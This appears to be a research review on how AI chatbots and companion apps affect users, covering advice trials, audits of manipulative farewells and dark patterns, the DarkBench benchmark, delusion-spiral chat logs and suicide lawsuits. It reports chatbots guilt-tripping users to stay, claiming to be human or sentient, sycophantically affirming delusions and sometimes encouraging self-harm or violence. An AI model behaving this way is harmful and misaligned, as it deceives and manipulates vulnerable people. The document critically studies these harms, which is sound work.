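The effect was small, and a p-value of 0.03 leaves a fair amount of doubt. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or for a day, and some in the two-week group may have treated it as a chance to change their habits. The finding is still compatible with the lack of effect in the other trials, because Zhao and colleagues took away all AI assistants, while the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano added a short daily chat for people who could already be using other AI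 tools.

### Following a chatbot's advice

People who ask a chatbot about their health or career have raised the subject themselves, so low exposure does little to protect them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested what they do with the answer. Participants had a single 20-minute conversation rather than using the chatbot repeatedly, but the researchers contacted them again two to three weeks later to see what had changed.

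Participants chose to discuss their health, career or relationships, and the researchers assigned most of them at random to one of eight versions of an advice chatbot. The rest, a control group, talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests. The first version of the study had 2,302 UK adults and used only GPT-4o. The researchers later expanded it to 6,474 people and added Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

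In the larger trial, 75% to 79% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group, according to a Japanese summary, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026). People followed health advice most often (71%) and work advice least often (61%). They were not much more cautious when more was at stake. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as finding that over 60% followed even high-stakes recommendations.

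The 79% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. More than half of the people who had only talked about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so some of the advice was probably easy to follow, or people were inclined to say yes. The study relied on participants' own reports and did not test what they would have done without the advice, so someone already planning to see a doctor would count as having followed the chatbot's suggestion to see one. Randomly assigning people different recommendations for the same problem would measure influence better.

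In one randomised comparison, from the first version of the trial, giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is modest, but the details came only from a few questionnaires, and a chatbot that someone has used for months may have far more information about them.

The advice did not lastingly improve people's well-being. In the larger trial, well-being rose briefly after both kinds of conversation but had returned to its earlier level by the follow-up, and people who had received personal advice fared no better. In the first version, people who followed advice reported greater improvements than people who did not, but this was equally true of those who had discussed hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

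The trial also found no sign that the advice made people's mental health worse. Between 6% and 8% of participants in the first version developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold by the follow-up, with similar rates in every group. Without a control group, a researcher could have mistaken those cases for harm caused by the chatbot.

These results come from a safer chatbot than the public uses, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 73 people (1.13%) in the larger trial would have received at least one such reply. If every conversation carried that same risk independently, someone who asked an unfiltered chatbot for advice once a week would have about a 45% chance of receiving a potentially harmful reply within a year.

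## Audits of companion apps and chat interfaces

Researchers had built, adjusted or filtered most of the chatbots in these trials. They study how commercial products behave by auditing them. They use a live product as a customer would, record what it writes and shows, and sort the records into categories. Usually two people sort the records separately and then compare their results.

An audit can show that a practice exists and, if the researchers sample systematically, how common it is. It cannot measure the harm, because the researchers observe testers rather than ordinary users. It also cannot show whether the company intended the practice.

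### Saying goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues audited what happens when a user tries to leave a companion app. They chose this moment because a goodbye makes the user's wishes clear, De Freitas told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they left.

The team held 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the tester sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then classified the reply, and they agreed almost every time. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a mental wellness app, produced none.

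The headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The average across all 1,200 goodbyes is 31%. Both averages weight every app equally, regardless of how many people use it, so neither measures the share of real goodbyes that get a manipulative reply.

The researchers then tested the tactics in three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, other people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

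| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Holds the user back, as if by force | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
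| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3.2% and was not in the experiments.)

All five replies kept people longer than the plain farewell. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an increase of up to 14-fold, which must refer to the number of messages. The baseline was almost zero because most people who got a plain farewell left without writing again. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained about three messages and 80 seconds. Some of those messages were probably little more than "What is it?", a natural response to being told there is one more thing to say.

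People who got the hint reported more curiosity, which was associated with staying longer. Anger was associated with more messages but not more time, which fits short, irritated replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt explained neither time nor messages, though people may feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. These links are correlational. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

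The hint was the most effective tactic and the least risky for a company, because it made people no more inclined to quit the app or complain about it. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting it. However, readers in the last experiment rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain farewell, although they did not hold it against the company. According to Harvard VPAL's research summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), curiosity seems less likely to keep people in the chat if they recognise the intent.

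A chatbot may behave differently after months of conversation with someone than after four messages. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but the participants were real users rather than testers.

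It is unclear how much of this behaviour companies intend. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the testers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be possessive because that is their role. Still, the differences between apps suggest that design matters. Flourish showed none of this behaviour, which De Freitas's team attributes to its focus on wellness. That explanation is plausible but rests on a single app.

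### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited whole apps. From a list of more than 130, they chose the five most widely used that let people customise a simulated partner or friend: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script for each app, which involved signing up, creating a character, trying the free features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, and cancelling. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived.

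The team looked mainly for dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. It divided most of them into those that hide or distort information and those that skew a choice, for example by placing a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". It also counted human-like features, stereotypes and erotic content.

| App | Distorted information | Skewed choices | Human-like features | Stereotypes and erotica |
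|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |

Another 89 dark patterns fitted neither kind. HiWaifu, for example, played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. Many of the patterns concerned money. All five apps used their own currencies, which make it harder to see what things cost, and Linky had slot-machine games. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any other.

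The table is a poor basis for ranking the apps because it reports counts, and the researchers had more chances to find something in apps with more screens. The two people who annotated each app disagreed on only about 8% of the dark patterns, but this was measured after they had met to discuss their notes. Most of the remaining disagreements were about degree, such as when an ordinary advertisement becomes manipulative. The audit is better evidence that these practices existed on popular apps in late 2025 and that a new user would come across them without looking for them.

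### Thirty-seven dark patterns

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, has published a broader catalogue that also covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. To compile it, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, collected dark patterns that other researchers had described in websites, games and social media. They kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. The patterns fall into five groups:

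- Exploiting data and memory: when a tester offered Meta AI a secret, it replied "your secret's safe with me", although company staff may be able to read chats.
- Misleading design: ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for "Keep chatting", while the way out was small plain text reading "This was helpful".
- Compromising autonomy to increase engagement: ChatGPT ended an answer with a teaser, offering to reveal something if the user wanted to hear it.
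- False emotional connection: an app called Cute AI pleaded with a user to stay and labelled the exit "still leave cruelly".
- Coercive selling: Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid subscription, according to a 2024 complaint.

The catalogue lists what could go wrong but does not measure how often it does. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet seen a chatbot demand payment to avoid deleting someone's memories. Some of the patterns they did observe are debatable. For example, they count ChatGPT and Claude as extracting personal data because both asked for room dimensions after a question about furniture, but a competent interior designer would ask for the same information.

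### How DarkBench scores a model

A manual audit takes weeks, and the product may change before the researchers publish. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, automated part of the work:

1. The researchers wrote prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, and used language models to expand the set to 660.
2. Each model under test answered every prompt once.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were also among the models under test, each judged whether the answer showed the behaviour.
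4. The score is the share of answers that did, so a lower score is better.

The six behaviours are favouring the developer's own products, building a friendship with the user ("user retention"), sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it ("sneaking").

The average score across 14 models was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. On user retention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% and Llama 3 70B scored 97%. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores, which suggests that a developer's training choices affect the scores.

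All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a historical baseline, not a measure of the chatbots people use now. The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour being measured, so the scores also don't show how the models behaved in everyday use. The overall average combines manipulation of the user with other harms, such as writing misinformation at the user's request.

The individual scores depend heavily on definitions. Sycophancy was the rarest behaviour in DarkBench, at 13%, but DarkBench defines it as dishonesty that reinforces someone's existing opinions. Using a broader measure, Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with the user in about half of the disputes where Reddit commenters had blamed that user. The judges may also be biased. Gemini was more lenient than the other two judges when judging whether Gemini models favoured Google's products.

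Kran and colleagues tested models without the private system prompts that companies add to their products, which is the largest gap in their study. A model that scored well could still power a companion app whose operator has instructed the model to beg users to stay.

### Human-like design

Human-like features made up 171 of the 575 observations in the five-app audit. More than a third of these features implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger. Others implied that it could act in the physical world, for instance by suggesting a walk or a coffee. Replika kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done while the user was away.

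Some chatbots still claim to be people. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that when a tester asked one on Character.AI in November 2026 whether it was human, it answered "Yes, I am". A second, playing Oscar Wilde, gave much the same answer. A user who has chosen to talk to Oscar Wilde is unlikely to be fooled, and such an app is meant to stay in character, but the answer is more troubling when the user is asking sincerely.

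There is a serious case for human-like design. Kran and colleagues classify it as a dark pattern, but they also cite research in which it helped people confide in a chatbot, comforted them and made them less lonely. However, it can also lead people to trust a chatbot too much or to rely on one when they need a professional. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier chatbot increased users' attachment but did not measurably change their emotional health.

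Much of the benefit may come from warmth, which doesn't require false claims. A chatbot can be kind to a lonely person without telling them that it is hungry or has spent the afternoon thinking about them.

### Memory

A chatbot's memory saves users from explaining their circumstances again in every conversation, and a companion app needs to remember basic facts, such as the user's name, to be useful. Memory also makes the product harder to leave, because the longer someone uses a chatbot, the more they would lose by switching to another, even a better one.

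Companies can charge for access to a chatbot's memories. In the audit, Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, but showed an offer to upgrade when the user tapped to see them. Several apps also exaggerated their characters' abilities, with claims such as "infinite" memory. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who lost two years of work after turning off ChatGPT's data consent option. Letting users export stored memories and conversations would keep most of the convenience and reduce lock-in.

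### Prompts to continue

ChatGPT and Claude often end a reply with a question or a suggested next step. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Michal Luria, a co-author of the catalogue, compares this to social media's endless feeds. The comparison is only partly fair, because a feed continues by itself while a chatbot user has to type something. The user may also want what the chatbot suggests, such as turning a recipe into a shopping list.

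A teaser is harder to defend, because the chatbot could have put the information in its answer. Like the hint in the farewell experiment, it makes people curious about something the chatbot has held back. Longer conversations also carry risks. According to 404 Media, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

Companion apps also prompt users to return after they leave. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. These features encourage a habit of using the app, whereas other daily reminders may help people with a habit they are trying to keep.

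### Paid intimacy

Earlier research by De Freitas, cited in Harvard Gazette, found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. Replika, Linky and Paradot turn the relationship into a game in which users level up through certain actions and unlock features such as more "intimacy". Replika also shows the companion's image behind the subscription offer, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys it something.

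In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity, though they accept that companions may provide cheap and accessible emotional support. A defender could add that these models are expensive to run and somebody has to pay. A subscription with a clear price is arguably a more honest way to charge than advertising, and adults who enjoy a romantic game are entitled to spend money on one.

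That defence is strongest when the app makes the price clear from the start. It does not cover blurred selfies or a feature that looks free until the user taps it, because in those cases the app asks for money only after raising the user's hopes. This sales technique is common, but here it is used to sell a character that has been telling the user it cares about them.

### Grief after an update

A company can also hurt attached users by changing the companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In the first, in February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced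 GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

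These figures are shares of posts, so they don't show what proportion of users were upset. An unpopular update brings complaints to any forum, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users. The researchers classified the language of posts and did not assess anyone clinically. The larger rise on the Replika forum may reflect closer relationships with the chatbot, as De Freitas's team suggests, but Replika also gave no warning, while OpenAI had announced its change in advance.

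De Freitas does not think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, and believes it can make people more resilient. He sees a danger in it because it leaves them exposed to a company's decisions. This creates a dilemma for developers. The GPT-5 update reduced the flattery that critics had objected to, but it distressed some users who had grown used to it. Leaving a harmful trait in place for their sake would expose new users to it. Advance notice and a gradual change seem a better compromise, though the Reddit data cannot show how much either would help.

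### Whether chat itself is the problem

Some criticism concerns the chat format itself, not just individual features. Joshi and colleagues argue that a chat window's resemblance to the ones people use to message friends is enough to signal that the conversation is private. The format also leads people to follow social manners. In the farewell experiment, 43% of the participants who kept writing after Jessie sent a message describing grabbing them by the arm and refusing to let them go replied politely.

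Telling people that they are talking to software may not help much. Luria told Karpas that almost all users already know this, but that knowing does not change how they respond. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed something similar in the 1990s with the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it was a toy and looked after it anyway. Luria therefore thinks that laws requiring regular reminders are based on a misunderstanding of how people use chatbots.

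AI companions are also spreading beyond apps. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) gives the example of Curio, which sells stuffed animals that talk to children as young as three.

However, several results suggest that the chat format alone does little harm. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to what people chose, but telling the chatbot to persuade them made a large difference. The chat app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. Chat seems to give companies an opportunity to manipulate people that a search box does not, and companies differ in how much they use it.

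Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies offer a version of their chatbot without the social and emotional layers, possibly as the default. Comparing that version with the usual one would help to separate the effects of those layers from the effects of the chat format. If people still felt they had to say goodbye to the version without them, that would suggest the format is more responsible.

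## Delusions, self-harm and suicide in chat logs, clinical reports and lawsuits

Nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot drives people to psychosis or suicide, so the evidence comes from companies' counts of conversations with their chatbots, chat logs that users have shared with researchers, clinical reports and lawsuits.

A delusion is a belief that someone holds on to despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. The press often writes about "AI psychosis", but this is not a clinical diagnosis, as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out. The term covers both people who develop delusions while using a chatbot heavily and people whose existing delusions get worse. A chatbot's share of the blame may be very different in the two cases.

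### How often the signs appear

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025 to look for disempowerment. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what a person values, the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower.

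1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might add to the risk, including the user's vulnerability.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that it had become real, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

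Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What Claude rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

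The "severe" rating for beliefs covers more than delusions. It includes responses in which Claude agreed that the government was plotting against a user, and others in which it confirmed someone's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats. The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

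Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a false belief and apparently acting on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. About 1 conversation in 5,600 showed a user acting in a way they seemed to regret, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because people may not return to the chat to describe what went wrong. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, and such users kept giving their conversations good ratings.

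The ratings are uncertain. Opus came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Outsiders also cannot repeat the count, because the conversations are private.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change substantially as its methods improved.

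### From a percentage to a number of people

Sharma and colleagues say more than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. Of 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% is 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning.

Some of those people will be false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people would be false alarms, and only about 160,000 would show the signs. The software must also miss some people, such as those who refer to suicide indirectly. OpenAI did not publish an error rate with its estimates, so outsiders cannot correct them.

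Even a correct flag doesn't show that the chatbot caused harm. Many users were ill or suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some opened it because they were in distress. A user who described a plan to die would count towards the 0.15% whether ChatGPT persuaded them to call a helpline or made them worse. The advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues needed a control group for the same reason, since some participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety whatever they had discussed.

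The Anthropic and OpenAI figures therefore measure different things. OpenAI estimated how many users seem to be in trouble, regardless of what the chatbot wrote to them, while Sharma and colleagues estimated how often Claude's replies could have contributed to a problem, though not how often they did.

### What chatbots wrote to people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o. Some participants answered an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

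Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Other users believed they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. One user started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

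The team, which included a psychiatrist, developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient". A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied the codes to every message, and the researchers checked a sample of 560. Its codes matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters. But for the code covering false claims by the chatbot about its own abilities, kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance.

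The chatbots were sycophantic in over 70% or over 80% of their messages (the paper gives both figures). This overstates the problem, because it includes summaries of what the user had just written, which a good counsellor also provides. It is harder to defend the 37.5% of messages in which the chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the conversation, or the 21.2% in which they implied that they were sentient. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

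Moore and colleagues read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 and 82 of them respectively. They then looked at how the chatbots responded:

| Chatbot's response | After a suicidal message | After a violent message |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for suicide, suggested outside help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
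| Encouraged or assisted the user | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper gives a rate of 33.3% for encouraging violence, and its introduction also gives a third, but one passage gives 17%. These percentages come from small numbers. A rate of 9.9% after 69 messages is about seven failures, perhaps with only a few people. Still, this is direct evidence that commercial chatbots sometimes encouraged people in a crisis to do harm, and it does not depend on anyone's account of what happened.

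It is harder to tell from the logs why the delusions grew. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a message that expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or infatuated users may have talked longer anyway. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, whom chatbots may flatter just as much. The researchers warn that their codes cannot distinguish a delusional conversation from an ordinary one.

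Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger set of conversations that had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs. Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, users asked it to confirm what they already suspected, and they built on its confirmation. Most of the conversations escalated in this way. Anthropic concludes that people give up their judgement voluntarily and Claude goes along with it. That is a fair description of the conversations, but someone in a psychotic episode is much less able to make a voluntary choice than someone asking for help with a text message.

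### Allan Brooks and the fifty reassurances

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He was suspicious and asked whether the chatbot was just hyping him up. It told him more than fifty times that the discovery was real, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarise press reports of such cases for a psychiatry podcast.

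Repeated reassurance can persuade people because each answer feels like new evidence. Suppose someone gives their formula a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, then asks a chatbot about it repeatedly. They treat each "yes" as an independent opinion, 1.2 times as likely if the formula is right as if it is wrong. After 50 such answers, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.2^50, or about 9,100, and the person is about 90% sure. But if the chatbot would say yes in either case, its answers provide no evidence, and the person should still put the chance at 1 in 1,000. Moore and colleagues cite simulation research suggesting that sycophancy could produce delusional beliefs.

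Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the complete Brooks conversation. According to a second-hand account by Winsome Marketing, he found systematic failures in how AI companies detect, report and respond to harm. Brooks had written to OpenAI's support team, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts from the chat, but received generic replies about personalisation settings. OpenAI could have handled that complaint better without changing its model.

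The case weakens the argument that chatbots only affect people who are already ill. It does not refute that argument, because a person can be vulnerable without a diagnosis and press reports cannot replace a clinical assessment. Jutla and colleagues also describe a man named Taylor, whose violent thoughts ChatGPT encouraged and who later died in a confrontation with police.

### Clinical reports and health records

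Published clinical evidence is still limited. Moore and colleagues describe two studies, neither of which used chat transcripts. Pierre and colleagues reported on one person's delusional experience with a chatbot. Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role.

A case report can establish the order of events better than a newspaper article, because a clinician can ask when the symptoms began and about other factors, such as drug use or lack of sleep. But it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Case notes cover more people, but they mention chatbots only if the patient brought them up or the psychiatrist asked. The 38 patients could therefore be a small fraction of those affected, and some of their illnesses might have taken the same course without a chatbot.

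Delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. The machine did not exist, so it could not have caused the delusions. A chatbot might likewise supply only the content of a delusion that would have developed around something else. Unlike the imaginary machine, however, a chatbot can reply to the patient and affirm the delusion.

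Chatbots may also help some people with mental illness. In a randomised trial cited by Moore and colleagues, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders received a purpose-built therapy chatbot, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. The result is weak evidence about general chatbots or companion apps, which aren't designed to treat illness, but it counts against the idea that talking to software about mental distress is inherently harmful.

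### The Raine case and the California lawsuits

A complaint sets out the plaintiff's allegations, often with selected quotations from the chat logs. Neither the complaint nor the company's denial is a legal finding.

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), describes the suit as the first wrongful-death case against the company. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death.

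Other families and users have since sued. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). This means that one court will handle the preparations for trial, including the exchange of evidence. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case and one by Allan Brooks. The judge decided that the cases raise common questions, but did not rule on whether the plaintiffs are right. The Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the plaintiffs' side, says in its *Case Update* that the cases concern GPT-4o and come from several California counties.

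More suits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to the suicide of her daughter, who had confided in it that night. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another, by a man with bipolar disorder who says that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He has to show only that ChatGPT made his illness worse, not that it caused it, but that may be just as hard to prove because bipolar disorder can get worse by itself.

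Companies sometimes admit a fact without accepting the conclusion drawn from it. Edelson has also filed suits over a shooting by someone who had used ChatGPT, and alleges that OpenAI did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. Neither the acknowledgement nor the apology establishes whether an alert would have prevented the shooting.

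### Character.AI

The best-known case against a companion app concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI and died by suicide. His mother sued the company in Florida in 2024 and called the product addictive and manipulative. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026 without a verdict, which leaves open whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

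Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company announced that a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and that user data will go to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

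In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves people with unpaid claims to seek payment alongside its other creditors. That may reduce what any remaining plaintiffs can recover. Bankruptcy also makes a court less likely to examine Character.AI's internal records at trial.

### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits that share large passages. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a suit by Texas, bringing the total to at least ten states.

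*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

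OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, works with outside experts and wants industry-wide rules, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The company also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The average does not rule out much heavier use by some teenagers, such as five hours a night.

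AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. A product change could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do next, but it would not rebut claims that earlier versions harmed people.

The state suits could succeed without settling the medical question of causation, because a consumer-protection case depends largely on whether what a company told its customers was misleading. A court could find that OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing without deciding what caused any particular death. The private suits have to address causation more directly, and the shared exchange of evidence in California may reveal complete chat logs and internal documents that researchers have never seen.

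### Whether chatbots cause the harm

Prior illness is the most obvious alternative explanation. People in distress talk to chatbots about their distress, so many people who became psychotic or suicidal would have long, disturbing chat logs even if chatbots were harmless. Illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, have grand ideas and type all night, and a relative who later reads the log may mistake the chatbot use for the cause of the episode.

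The timing of events can help separate these explanations. Brooks, for example, seems to have started with an ordinary interest and become convinced during the conversation. But delusions often develop gradually, so the first symptoms may come before the first messages in a log.

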